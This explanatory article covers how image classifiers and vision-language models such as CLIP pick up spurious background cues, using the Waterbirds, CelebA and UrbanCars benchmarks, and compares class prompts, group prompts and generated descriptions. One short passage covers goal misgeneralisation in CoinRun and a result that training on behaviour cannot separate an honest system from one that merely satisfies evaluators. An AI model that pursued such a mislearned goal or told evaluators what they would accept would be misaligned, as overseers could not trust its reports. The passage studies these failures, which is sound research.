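# Using natural-language descriptions to tell vision-language models which concept is meant

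## What is ambiguous when a classifier learns from labelled images?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Its developers usually label a collection of pictures and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing down what a cow looks like. The labels are then the only evidence of what the developers mean by "cow", and they are indirect evidence, because a picture labelled "cow" also contains grass, sky and particular lighting. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text and can judge how well a sentence fits an image, so developers can also describe the category in words. Researchers have tested whether a description can settle which concept the developers mean when the labels fit more than one.

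Suppose that every training picture of a cow has grass behind it and every picture of a camel has sand. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this case to show that a classifier that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background can both reach perfect accuracy on these pictures. More pictures of the same kind would not help decide between the two classifiers, but one correctly labelled picture of a cow on sand would be enough, because the first classifier outputs "cow" and the second outputs "camel".

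The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach all described water, shore or the absence of people. The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, which stay in one place and so photograph many animals against nearly the same background. A classifier trained at some locations mislabelled 19% of animal images from those locations and 41% from new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the second was still more than double the first, so the scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also change with location, and cropping doesn't remove their effects.

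In the cow example, the animal is the core attribute, a feature of the concept the user intends. The ground is a spurious attribute, which goes with the label in the data but isn't part of the intended concept. Which attribute is core depends on the user. If someone wanted to sort the same photographs by terrain, the ground would be core and the animal spurious, even with the same labels. It can also be hard to say exactly what a core attribute includes. Lee and colleagues cite a medical example, a chest X-ray dataset that includes patients with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a thin chest drain, which is visible in many of these patients' images. A classifier trained on the dataset can learn to detect drains, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones a diagnosis would help.

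### Underspecification

Lee and colleagues call such data underspecified, a term they take from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several plausible classifiers fit the data equally well, and the data offer no further reason to prefer one. To make this exact, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of classifiers under consideration, $p$ the distribution from which the labelled images come, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected error of a classifier $f$ on images from $p$. The $\varepsilon$-optimal set is

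$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The set contains every classifier whose error is at most $\varepsilon$. The error is an expectation over the whole distribution, so every member of the set also does well on new pictures from the same source. Developers normally check a classifier on labelled images held back from training. This check guards against memorisation, but it cannot distinguish the animal classifier from the ground classifier, because both pass.

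The ambiguity is worse when the two attributes always occur together in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a collection in which 80% of the cows stand in green pastures. If the camels are on sand equally often, a classifier that looks only at the ground errs on 20% of the images, which puts it outside the $\varepsilon$-optimal set for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.2. The labels on those images are evidence against classifying by the ground. If every cow were on grass and every camel on sand, the same classifier would make no errors and would belong to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Many remedies for spurious correlation give more weight to the labelled images that break the pattern, so they cannot help when there are no such images.

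Neural networks trained in that situation tend to rely on whatever feature is simplest or most salient. Lee and colleagues tested this with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck. They then scored the classifiers on identifying the vehicle in images where digit and vehicle varied independently. Ordinary training and two methods designed for partial correlation all did no better than 50%, which is what a classifier would score if it used only the digit.

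Labelled images can fit many more than two candidate concepts. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, discusses images in which one handwritten digit sits above an identical one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but a classifier could equally use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong suggests that new images, even without labels, show which of these possibilities deserve attention, because they show which features no longer occur together.

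### Learned goals

The same ambiguity arises when a program learns a goal from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Moving to the coin and moving right earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training.

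Success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, the trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline that chose random rightward moves. Counterexamples help, as they do with images. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became rarer as more training levels had a randomly placed coin.

More recent work suggests that what an agent learns in such cases is fairly systematic. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a single coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects they had not seen together. Nothing in the training favoured "cross" over "red", but the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Their choices were consistent enough that, in about 90% of held-out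 pairs, one score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. The mazes were small and the networks simple, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other systems.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. An honest system and one that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would accept can behave identically throughout training. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Similarly, when the labels on a set of images fit two concepts, better labels that still fit both do not remove the ambiguity.

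Armstrong and his collaborators use the term model splintering for cases where features that used to occur together stop doing so in a new setting, so that a concept built on them no longer applies cleanly. Their response is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept defined in a narrow setting to new ones as its author intended. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined by the stopping of the heart. The definition worked while a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always occurred together, but once heart transplants became possible, a police robot that relied on it would arrest the surgeons. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to classifiers. The classifier must reproduce a desired concept on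 a new distribution of images, using labelled images from the old distribution and unlabelled images from the new one. When the features are completely correlated in the labelled images, this information does not determine which concept is desired, so the method first learns several classifiers that disagree on the new images and leaves the choice among them to a later step.

### How CLIP classifies an image from text

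That choice needs information from outside the labels, and words are an obvious source. The best-known model that connects words to images is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and nobody assigned the images to categories.

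CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is called an embedding. Because both kinds of embedding lie in one shared space, it is possible to compare a picture with a sentence directly. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

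$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch has about a billion possible combinations of an image and a text, but only 32,768 of them are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity between each image and the text that came with it, and to lower the similarity of all the other combinations.

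Classification then needs no further training, which is why it goes by the name zero-shot. The user writes a prompt $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". With $\phi_I$ for the image encoder and $\phi_T$ for the text encoder, the predicted class for an image $x$ is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big),$$

the class whose prompt embedding is most similar to the image embedding. The rule is purely comparative. If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the cow prompt and 0.22 to the camel prompt, the output is "cow", however poor a match either figure may be in absolute terms.

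With two classes the rule has a simple geometric form. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two prompt embeddings, scaled to length one. The classifier picks class 1 exactly when

$$\phi_I(x) \cdot (u_1 - u_2) > 0.$$

As Radford and colleagues observe, the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. With two classes, the weights are the difference between the two prompt embeddings, so any difference between the embeddings can influence the decision. If the embedding of "cow" lies partly in the direction of grass and that of "camel" partly in the direction of sand, the decision depends partly on the ground, although neither prompt mentions it.

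The method is accurate on ordinary tests. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 vision-language models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, and one of the newer models scored 85.0%. But these scores are averages over typical photographs and do not show which attribute the classifier used.

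### Waterbirds and CelebA

To find that out, researchers need images on which the core and spurious attributes conflict. Most of the work on this problem relies on two benchmarks that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Both divide images into four groups, each containing the images that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute.

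Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background, so the correlation is strong but partial. There are 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. The group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024) agree with both figures, and 56 is about 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds, as expected.

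CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair colours, and gender is the spurious attribute. The 162,770 training images show 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Researchers usually report results on CelebA alongside Waterbirds, but the correlations differ in kind. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label for 95% of training images. In CelebA, a rule that labelled every woman blond and every man not blond would be wrong on 45% of training images, because most of the women are not blond. Gender is useful in CelebA only in combination with the hair. Since just 2% of the men are blond, a classifier gains a little by requiring stronger evidence of blond hair for men.

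The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. If $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \ \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y].$$

The table below shows why this measure is preferable to the average, using the real group sizes of Waterbirds and two invented classifiers. One classifier uses only the background. The other mostly uses the bird but relies on the background when uncertain.

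| Group | Training images | Share | Background only | Mostly bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 97% |
| Average, weighted by training share | | | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Average over the test images | | | 50.0% | 87.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | | 0% | 60% |

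A classifier that ignores the bird has an average accuracy of 95% when each group is weighted by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those images, so getting all of them wrong lowers this average by little more than a point. The average over the test images is lower because the test set places each kind of bird on land and water equally often. Sagawa and colleagues report the weighted average, and averages from different papers may not be comparable.

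In their experiments, ordinary training produced a classifier close to the second invented one, with an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. When they stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report a worst-group accuracy of 73.2% for ordinary training on Waterbirds. The size of a claimed improvement therefore depends a good deal on the baseline. Sampling error also matters, at least for CelebA. Its test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

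When the correlation is only partial, classifiers can do much better than these baselines without using language. Luo and colleagues report a method that reaches 92.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds using group labels, and their own method reaches 89.5% without them. To create Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues removed the 240 counterexamples from the 4,795 training images, leaving only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A pair of ordinarily trained networks then scored 34.8% on the worst group, which is worse than random guessing.

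The labels in Waterbirds-CC don't indicate whether the bird or the background is the intended concept, but the word "waterbird" might. Radford and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on examples has to infer the concept indirectly, and many hypotheses may fit the examples, whereas a prompt can specify the concept directly. They think this is probably why zero-shot CLIP matched, on average, a linear classifier trained on the same image embeddings with four labelled images per class. On a dataset of flowers and another of satellite images, however, training on one labelled image per class worked better than the prompt. A prompt may also be less direct than it looks, because CLIP learned its words from photographs on the internet, where cows presumably stand on grass too, and Sarridis and colleagues warn that this kind of training exploits such co-occurrences. A prompt may therefore supply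 the information missing from the labels, but only if the model's embedding of "cow" represents the animal more than the pasture.

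## Is naming the class enough to convey the intended concept?

CLIP can classify by the background even when the prompt names the right class. For example, suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first is positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird, and the second is positive for a water background and negative for a land background. A photograph of a waterbird on land has the embedding (0.6, −0.8), where the background coordinate is larger in magnitude because scenery fills most of the picture.

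The prompt "a photo of a waterbird" mentions no background, so its second coordinate ought to be zero. But suppose the model learned the word mainly from photographs with water in them, and the prompt's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the embedding of "a photo of a landbird" is (−0.6, −0.8). These vectors all have length one, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

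$$\text{waterbird: } (0.6)(0.6) + (-0.8)(0.8) = -0.28$$

$$\text{landbird: } (0.6)(-0.6) + (-0.8)(-0.8) = +0.28$$

The output is "landbird". The bird contributes 0.36 to the right answer and the background contributes 0.64 to the wrong one. The same prompts give these results for all four groups:

| Image | Embedding | Similarity to "waterbird" | Similarity to "landbird" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
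| Waterbird on water | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | −1.00 | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.28 | landbird |
| Landbird on water | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −0.28 | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00 | 1.00 | landbird |

The output follows the background in every row, although both prompts name birds. With prompts at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), every row would be correct. More generally, let a waterbird on land have the embedding $(a, -b)$ and let the two prompts be $(p, q)$ and $(-p, -q)$, with all four numbers positive. The output is correct when $ap > bq$, or

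$$\frac{q}{p} < \frac{a}{b}.$$

The left side is the ratio of background to bird in the prompt, and the right side is the ratio of bird to background in the image. Even a little background in the prompt can therefore cause an error if the background dominates the image. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a landbird over water. The "waterbird" prompt is 0.6 bird and 0.4 water, but the image is 0.3 bird and 0.7 water, and the output is still wrong.

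### How the background gets into the text embedding

CLIP's training doesn't indicate which part of a picture a caption refers to. If most photographs captioned "waterbird" show water and most other photographs don't, training rewards moving the embedding of "waterbird" towards water, because this brings it closer to its own photographs and further from the others. Photographs of water without birds reduce the benefit, but the bird and the water together still identify the right photographs more reliably than the bird alone.

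Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove a version of this for a simplified model with linear encoders. Each image-text pair has one feature for the object and one for the background, and the background agrees with the class in almost all training pairs. Let the object feature have mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the background feature mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. If $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$, the error rate on images whose background conflicts with the class is, apart from terms that vanish in large datasets, at least $1 - \Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

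$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu - 1)^2 s^2}}.$$

For example, with $\sigma = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $\mu = 2$, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%. The matching result guarantees an accuracy of about 98% on images whose background agrees with the class.

Captions that mention the background do not necessarily stop a model from relying on it. Wang and colleagues continued CLIP's training on pictures in which most objects of each class had the same background colour, then tested it on other background colours. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 68.3% on the test before this extra training. Afterwards, it scored 0.8% if the captions named only the object and 0.2% if they also named the background colour.

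The same effect appears with real captions. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares the frequency of a pair with what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

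Qu and Xie then generated images for 200,000 pairs, each showing an ImageNet object with a second object, and measured how often a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest mutual information than for the 5% with the lowest. The image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would exaggerate the gap, but real photographs gave a similar result. When they pasted a small picture of a second object onto a photograph, accuracy was up to 10 points lower if the two objects rarely shared a caption.

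These experiments measure the two encoders together. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) tested the text embeddings more directly by comparing prompts that name an animal with pictures of its habitat without the animal. "A photo of a camel" was a good match for deserts with no camels, and "a photo of a cow" for pastures with no cows. The same pattern held for polar bears and glaciers and for pandas and bamboo forest. The prompt for a dog showed no comparable difference between forest and desert, so how much background information an embedding contains seems to depend on the word.

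### Class prompts on Waterbirds and CelebA

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, tested three CLIP models on Waterbirds with the class prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". The largest, ViT-L/14, averaged 83.7% accuracy but scored only 31.9% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 41.4% for the smaller ViT-B/32 and 35.4% for ResNet-50. Random guessing would score 50% on any group. The networks that Lee and colleagues trained on Waterbirds-CC, where the labels fit bird and background equally well, scored 34.8%, so by this measure the class names did little or nothing to show whether the bird or the background was meant.

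Worst-group accuracy does not show how many of the errors are due to the background, however. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, report all four groups for two CLIP models, one of them a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images:

| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
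| Waterbird on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

ResNet-50 behaves much like the two-axis example, with high accuracy when bird and background agree and low accuracy when they conflict. ViT-L/14 also leans towards "landbird" whatever the background, since it misclassifies 44% of waterbirds even when they are on water. Moving a waterbird from water to land lowers accuracy by about 22 points for ViT-L/14 and about 33 for ResNet-50. ViT-L/14 therefore depends less on the background, although its worst-group accuracy is lower.

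Dai and Joshi checked the role of the background by erasing it from the images. In all three models they tested, accuracy rose for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land but fell for waterbirds on water. The Waterbirds benchmark may also add some errors. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports that some background photographs in the benchmark already contain birds, so the label may describe only one of the birds in the picture.

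The image embeddings contain enough information to do much better than class prompts do. Dai and Joshi trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a ViT-L/14 encoder, using group labels to balance the four groups. It reached 85.7% on the worst group, compared with 35.7% for class prompts on the same embeddings. They then searched for a prompt whose embedding would match the trained classifier's weights. The search method recovered ordinary phrases about animals and food in roughly 80% of trials, but for the landbird classifier it produced strings such as "tman photo hyuk landbird". The search may have missed a good prompt, or there may be no text embedding that matches the weights.

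CLIP does much better on CelebA. Yang and colleagues left the dataset out of their experiments because CLIP was no less accurate on blond men, where ordinarily trained classifiers do badly. They concluded that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% for ViT-L/14 with class prompts, compared with the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues report for ordinary training. The worst group in their analysis was dark-haired men, which should have been easy if CLIP had learned that blond hair goes with women.

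A class prompt avoids the correlations in the user's labelled images, but the correlations CLIP learned from the web can be hard to anticipate. Yang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognised 30.8% of the pacifiers in ImageNet's validation images when no baby was in the picture. Its accuracy was 69 points higher when there was a baby. This result comes from at most 50 pictures, but it shows a kind of error that a user checking for correlations with gender or scenery would miss.

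### Naming the background as well

If the problem is that the prompt doesn't mention the background, an obvious fix is to add it. Group prompts do this with one prompt for each combination of bird and background, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land" and "a photo of a landbird in land". The classifier finds the best match among the four prompts and outputs the bird it names. This works perfectly in the two-axis example if the group prompts have the same embeddings as the images they describe. A waterbird on land then has a similarity of 1 to its own prompt and 0.28 to the prompt for a landbird on land, which differs only in the bird.

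In practice, the results vary widely. The table lists the Waterbirds figures that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report, including some from Adila and colleagues for two other vision-language models, ALIGN and AltCLIP.

| Model | Worst group, class prompts | Worst group, group prompts | Average, class prompts | Average, group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 49.8% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
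| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 43.5% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 10.4% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 29.4% | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 5.8% | 72.0% | 72.5% |

Group prompts helped ResNet-50 considerably, but they caused ViT-L/14 and ALIGN to misclassify about nine in ten images in their worst groups. They usually did harm on other datasets too. Worst-group accuracy fell in nine of the twelve comparisons in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tables, which include CelebA, a set of chest X-rays and a set of satellite images.

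The wording may be part of the explanation. People seldom write "a waterbird in land", and a text encoder trained on few examples of the phrase may not combine its parts correctly. The resulting text embedding could still reflect the "water" in "waterbird" despite the addition of "in land".

Another likely cause is that some prompts are closer than others to every image. Let $m$ be the average of all the image embeddings, and write an image's embedding as $m + d$, where $d$ is what distinguishes it from the average. Its similarity to a prompt $t$ is then

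$$(m + d) \cdot t = m \cdot t + d \cdot t.$$

For a given prompt, the term $m \cdot t$ is the same for every image, so a large value raises the prompt's score regardless of what the image shows. With two class prompts, this biases the classifier towards one class, as ViT-L/14 is biased towards "landbird". With four group prompts, a single prompt with a large value can score highest on many images that it does not describe.

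Subtracting $m$ from the image embeddings removes the head start. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried this kind of correction, mean-centring, as a baseline for their own method. With group prompts, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose from 10.4% to 66.5%, while ViT-B/32 reached 58.9% and ResNet-50 reached 58.4%. Class prompts gained less on average, reaching 53.7%, 47.2% and 45.8% for the three models in the same order. After centring, group prompts were better than class prompts for all three CLIP models, which suggests that head starts account for much of the change of sign. There are no such figures for ALIGN or AltCLIP. Mean-centring requires a collection of images from the task, and the result may depend on which images are in it.

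Averaging the prompts is another way to stop the backgrounds from competing. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) describes a method that combines each class prompt with every background description and averages the results into one embedding per class. In the two-axis example, the average of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) is (0.6, 0), which has no background component. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests, the method reached 64.2% on the worst group with ViT-L/14 and 60.3% with ViT-B/32, but only 39.9% with ResNet-50, below the 49.8% from ordinary group prompts.

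The apparent benefit of group prompts also depends on the class prompts used for comparison. For ViT-B/32, Adila and colleagues and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues both report 43.5% with group prompts. With class prompts, Adila and colleagues report 27.9%, while Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 41.4%, so the gain is about 16 points in the first paper and 2 in the second. The wording of the class prompts may explain part of this difference. *SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration for Mitigating Multimodal Bias* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists Adila and colleagues' class prompts as "an image of landbird" and "an image of waterbird".

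### Do larger models solve the problem?

All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones might separate the animal from its surroundings. Sarridis and colleagues tested this by comparing 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, drawn from 16 model families and 24 training datasets. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

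UrbanCars has two spurious attributes. Its makers pasted city cars and country cars onto city and country backgrounds, then added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups, and in the hardest of them both the background and the object conflict with the car. Sarridis and colleagues used prompts with types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", because "urban car" would itself have mentioned the background. ("Waterbird" has the same defect.)

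They then computed rank correlations, which equal 1 if a larger model always does better and 0 if size and performance are unrelated:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, but size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The correlation for CelebA is harder to interpret, since CLIP may not use gender there, and larger models may just be better at recognising hair colour. ImageNet accuracy also does not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

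The exact correlations depend on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 sentence templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still far below the 0.68 for ImageNet.

Large models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Eleven sets of such models gave 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. It averaged 0.6 points lower than the smaller model on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

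The UrbanCars figure is weak evidence that increasing model size hurts performance. The larger model was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, and many pairs share a model, because a set of four models contributes six pairs. The negative average also comes mostly from SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. The average change in the other 17 pairs is about +1.5 points. Individual results were erratic. In one set of four CLIP models trained on the same data, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest.

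Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on the training data, especially curation, the selection of better image-text pairs from a web crawl. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The paper attributes the whole 25-point gap to curation, but the two averages cover different kinds of model, and filtering was not the only step in making DFNDR-2B.

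DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because DataComp-1B was filtered from the same source as CommonPool-1B. Training on either dataset gave an average of 62.0% on UrbanCars, but training on the filtered data gave a much better result on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). Curation probably helps in some cases, but the size of its benefit on UrbanCars is uncertain.

An earlier test, CounterAnimal, produced more favourable results on model size. Wang and colleagues built it from photographs of 45 kinds of animal on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They labelled the background of each photograph and ran a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with prompts that named only the animal. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate in an easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a hard group. The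 model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

Across all the animals, accuracy fell from 67.1% on easy backgrounds to 37.0% on hard ones. This drop overstates the problem for CLIP in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using that model's errors. But other CLIP models also did worse on the hard backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, fell from 85.4% to 70.3%. Conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels had smaller drops than CLIP models with the same architecture. A ViT-B/16 lost 10 points when trained on ImageNet and 14 to 21 points, depending on the training data, when trained as a CLIP model. Some of CLIP's loss may therefore come from correlations in web captions that are weaker in ImageNet.

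Larger models did better on CounterAnimal. Among CLIP models trained on the dataset LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. Filtering the training data also helped, but adding more data alone did not. The finding about size seems to contradict the UrbanCars result, but CounterAnimal varies only the background, whereas the worst group in UrbanCars can also have a misleading object.

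Sarridis and colleagues' breakdown of UrbanCars supports this explanation. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.49 on images where only the background conflicted with the car, 0.25 where only the added object did, and 0.16 where both did. Larger models may therefore be better at ignoring a conflicting background but not much better at ignoring a misleading object beside the one the prompt names.

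## Does a more detailed description of the class help?

If CLIP's embedding of "waterbird" includes some water, a longer description might correct it by naming parts of the bird, such as webbed feet. Writing descriptions by hand for hundreds of classes would be slow, so Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, had the language model GPT-3 write them. They asked it which features are useful for recognising each class in a photo. They then attached the class name to each feature, because a long tail on a mouse is still shorter than a short tail on an elephant. The score of class $c$ for image $x$ is the average similarity over its set of sentences $D(c)$:

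$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(d)\big).$$

The table shows GPT-3's features for a lemur, with invented similarities for a photograph in which the tail is hidden.

| Feature added to "lemur" | Similarity |
|---|---|
| four-limbed primate | 0.31 |
| black, grey, white, brown or red-brown | 0.29 |
| wet and hairless nose with curved nostrils | 0.27 |
| long tail | 0.22 |
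| large eyes | 0.30 |
| furry body | 0.29 |
| clawed hands and feet | 0.28 |
| **Average** | **0.28** |

If the average for every other class is below 0.28, the output is "lemur". The hidden tail lowers the score only slightly.

A user can read the list of features and change it. GPT-3's features for a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier did poorly on non-Western weddings. Menon and Vondrick added versions with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and accuracy rose considerably on a test set of ten photographs from each of four traditions.

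On ImageNet, the descriptions raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 58.5% to 63.0%, but most of this gain depends on how the compared prompts are worded. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) began all prompts with "a photo of a", both with and without descriptions, and the gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.1. When Menon and Vondrick used 80 hand-written templates both with and without descriptions, the gain was 0.4 points.

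### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth and colleagues doubted that the content of the descriptions produced even the smaller gain. GPT-3 had listed "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which was a dish in that dataset, and some features were smells. Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the features with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". Each class gets 30 of these, with lengths that match the class names in the dataset. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets with ViT-B/32.

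| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 58.6% |
| One random set of GPT-3's features, the same for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3's features with the words shuffled | 57.6% |
| GPT-3's features for a different class | 55.0% |

Random text did as well as real descriptions. With two other CLIP models, the real descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

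Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to averaging over many prompts. The formula makes this plausible. If $v$ is the image embedding and $u_d$ the embedding of sentence $d$, all scaled to length one, then

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} v \cdot u_d \;=\; v \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} u_d\Big).$$

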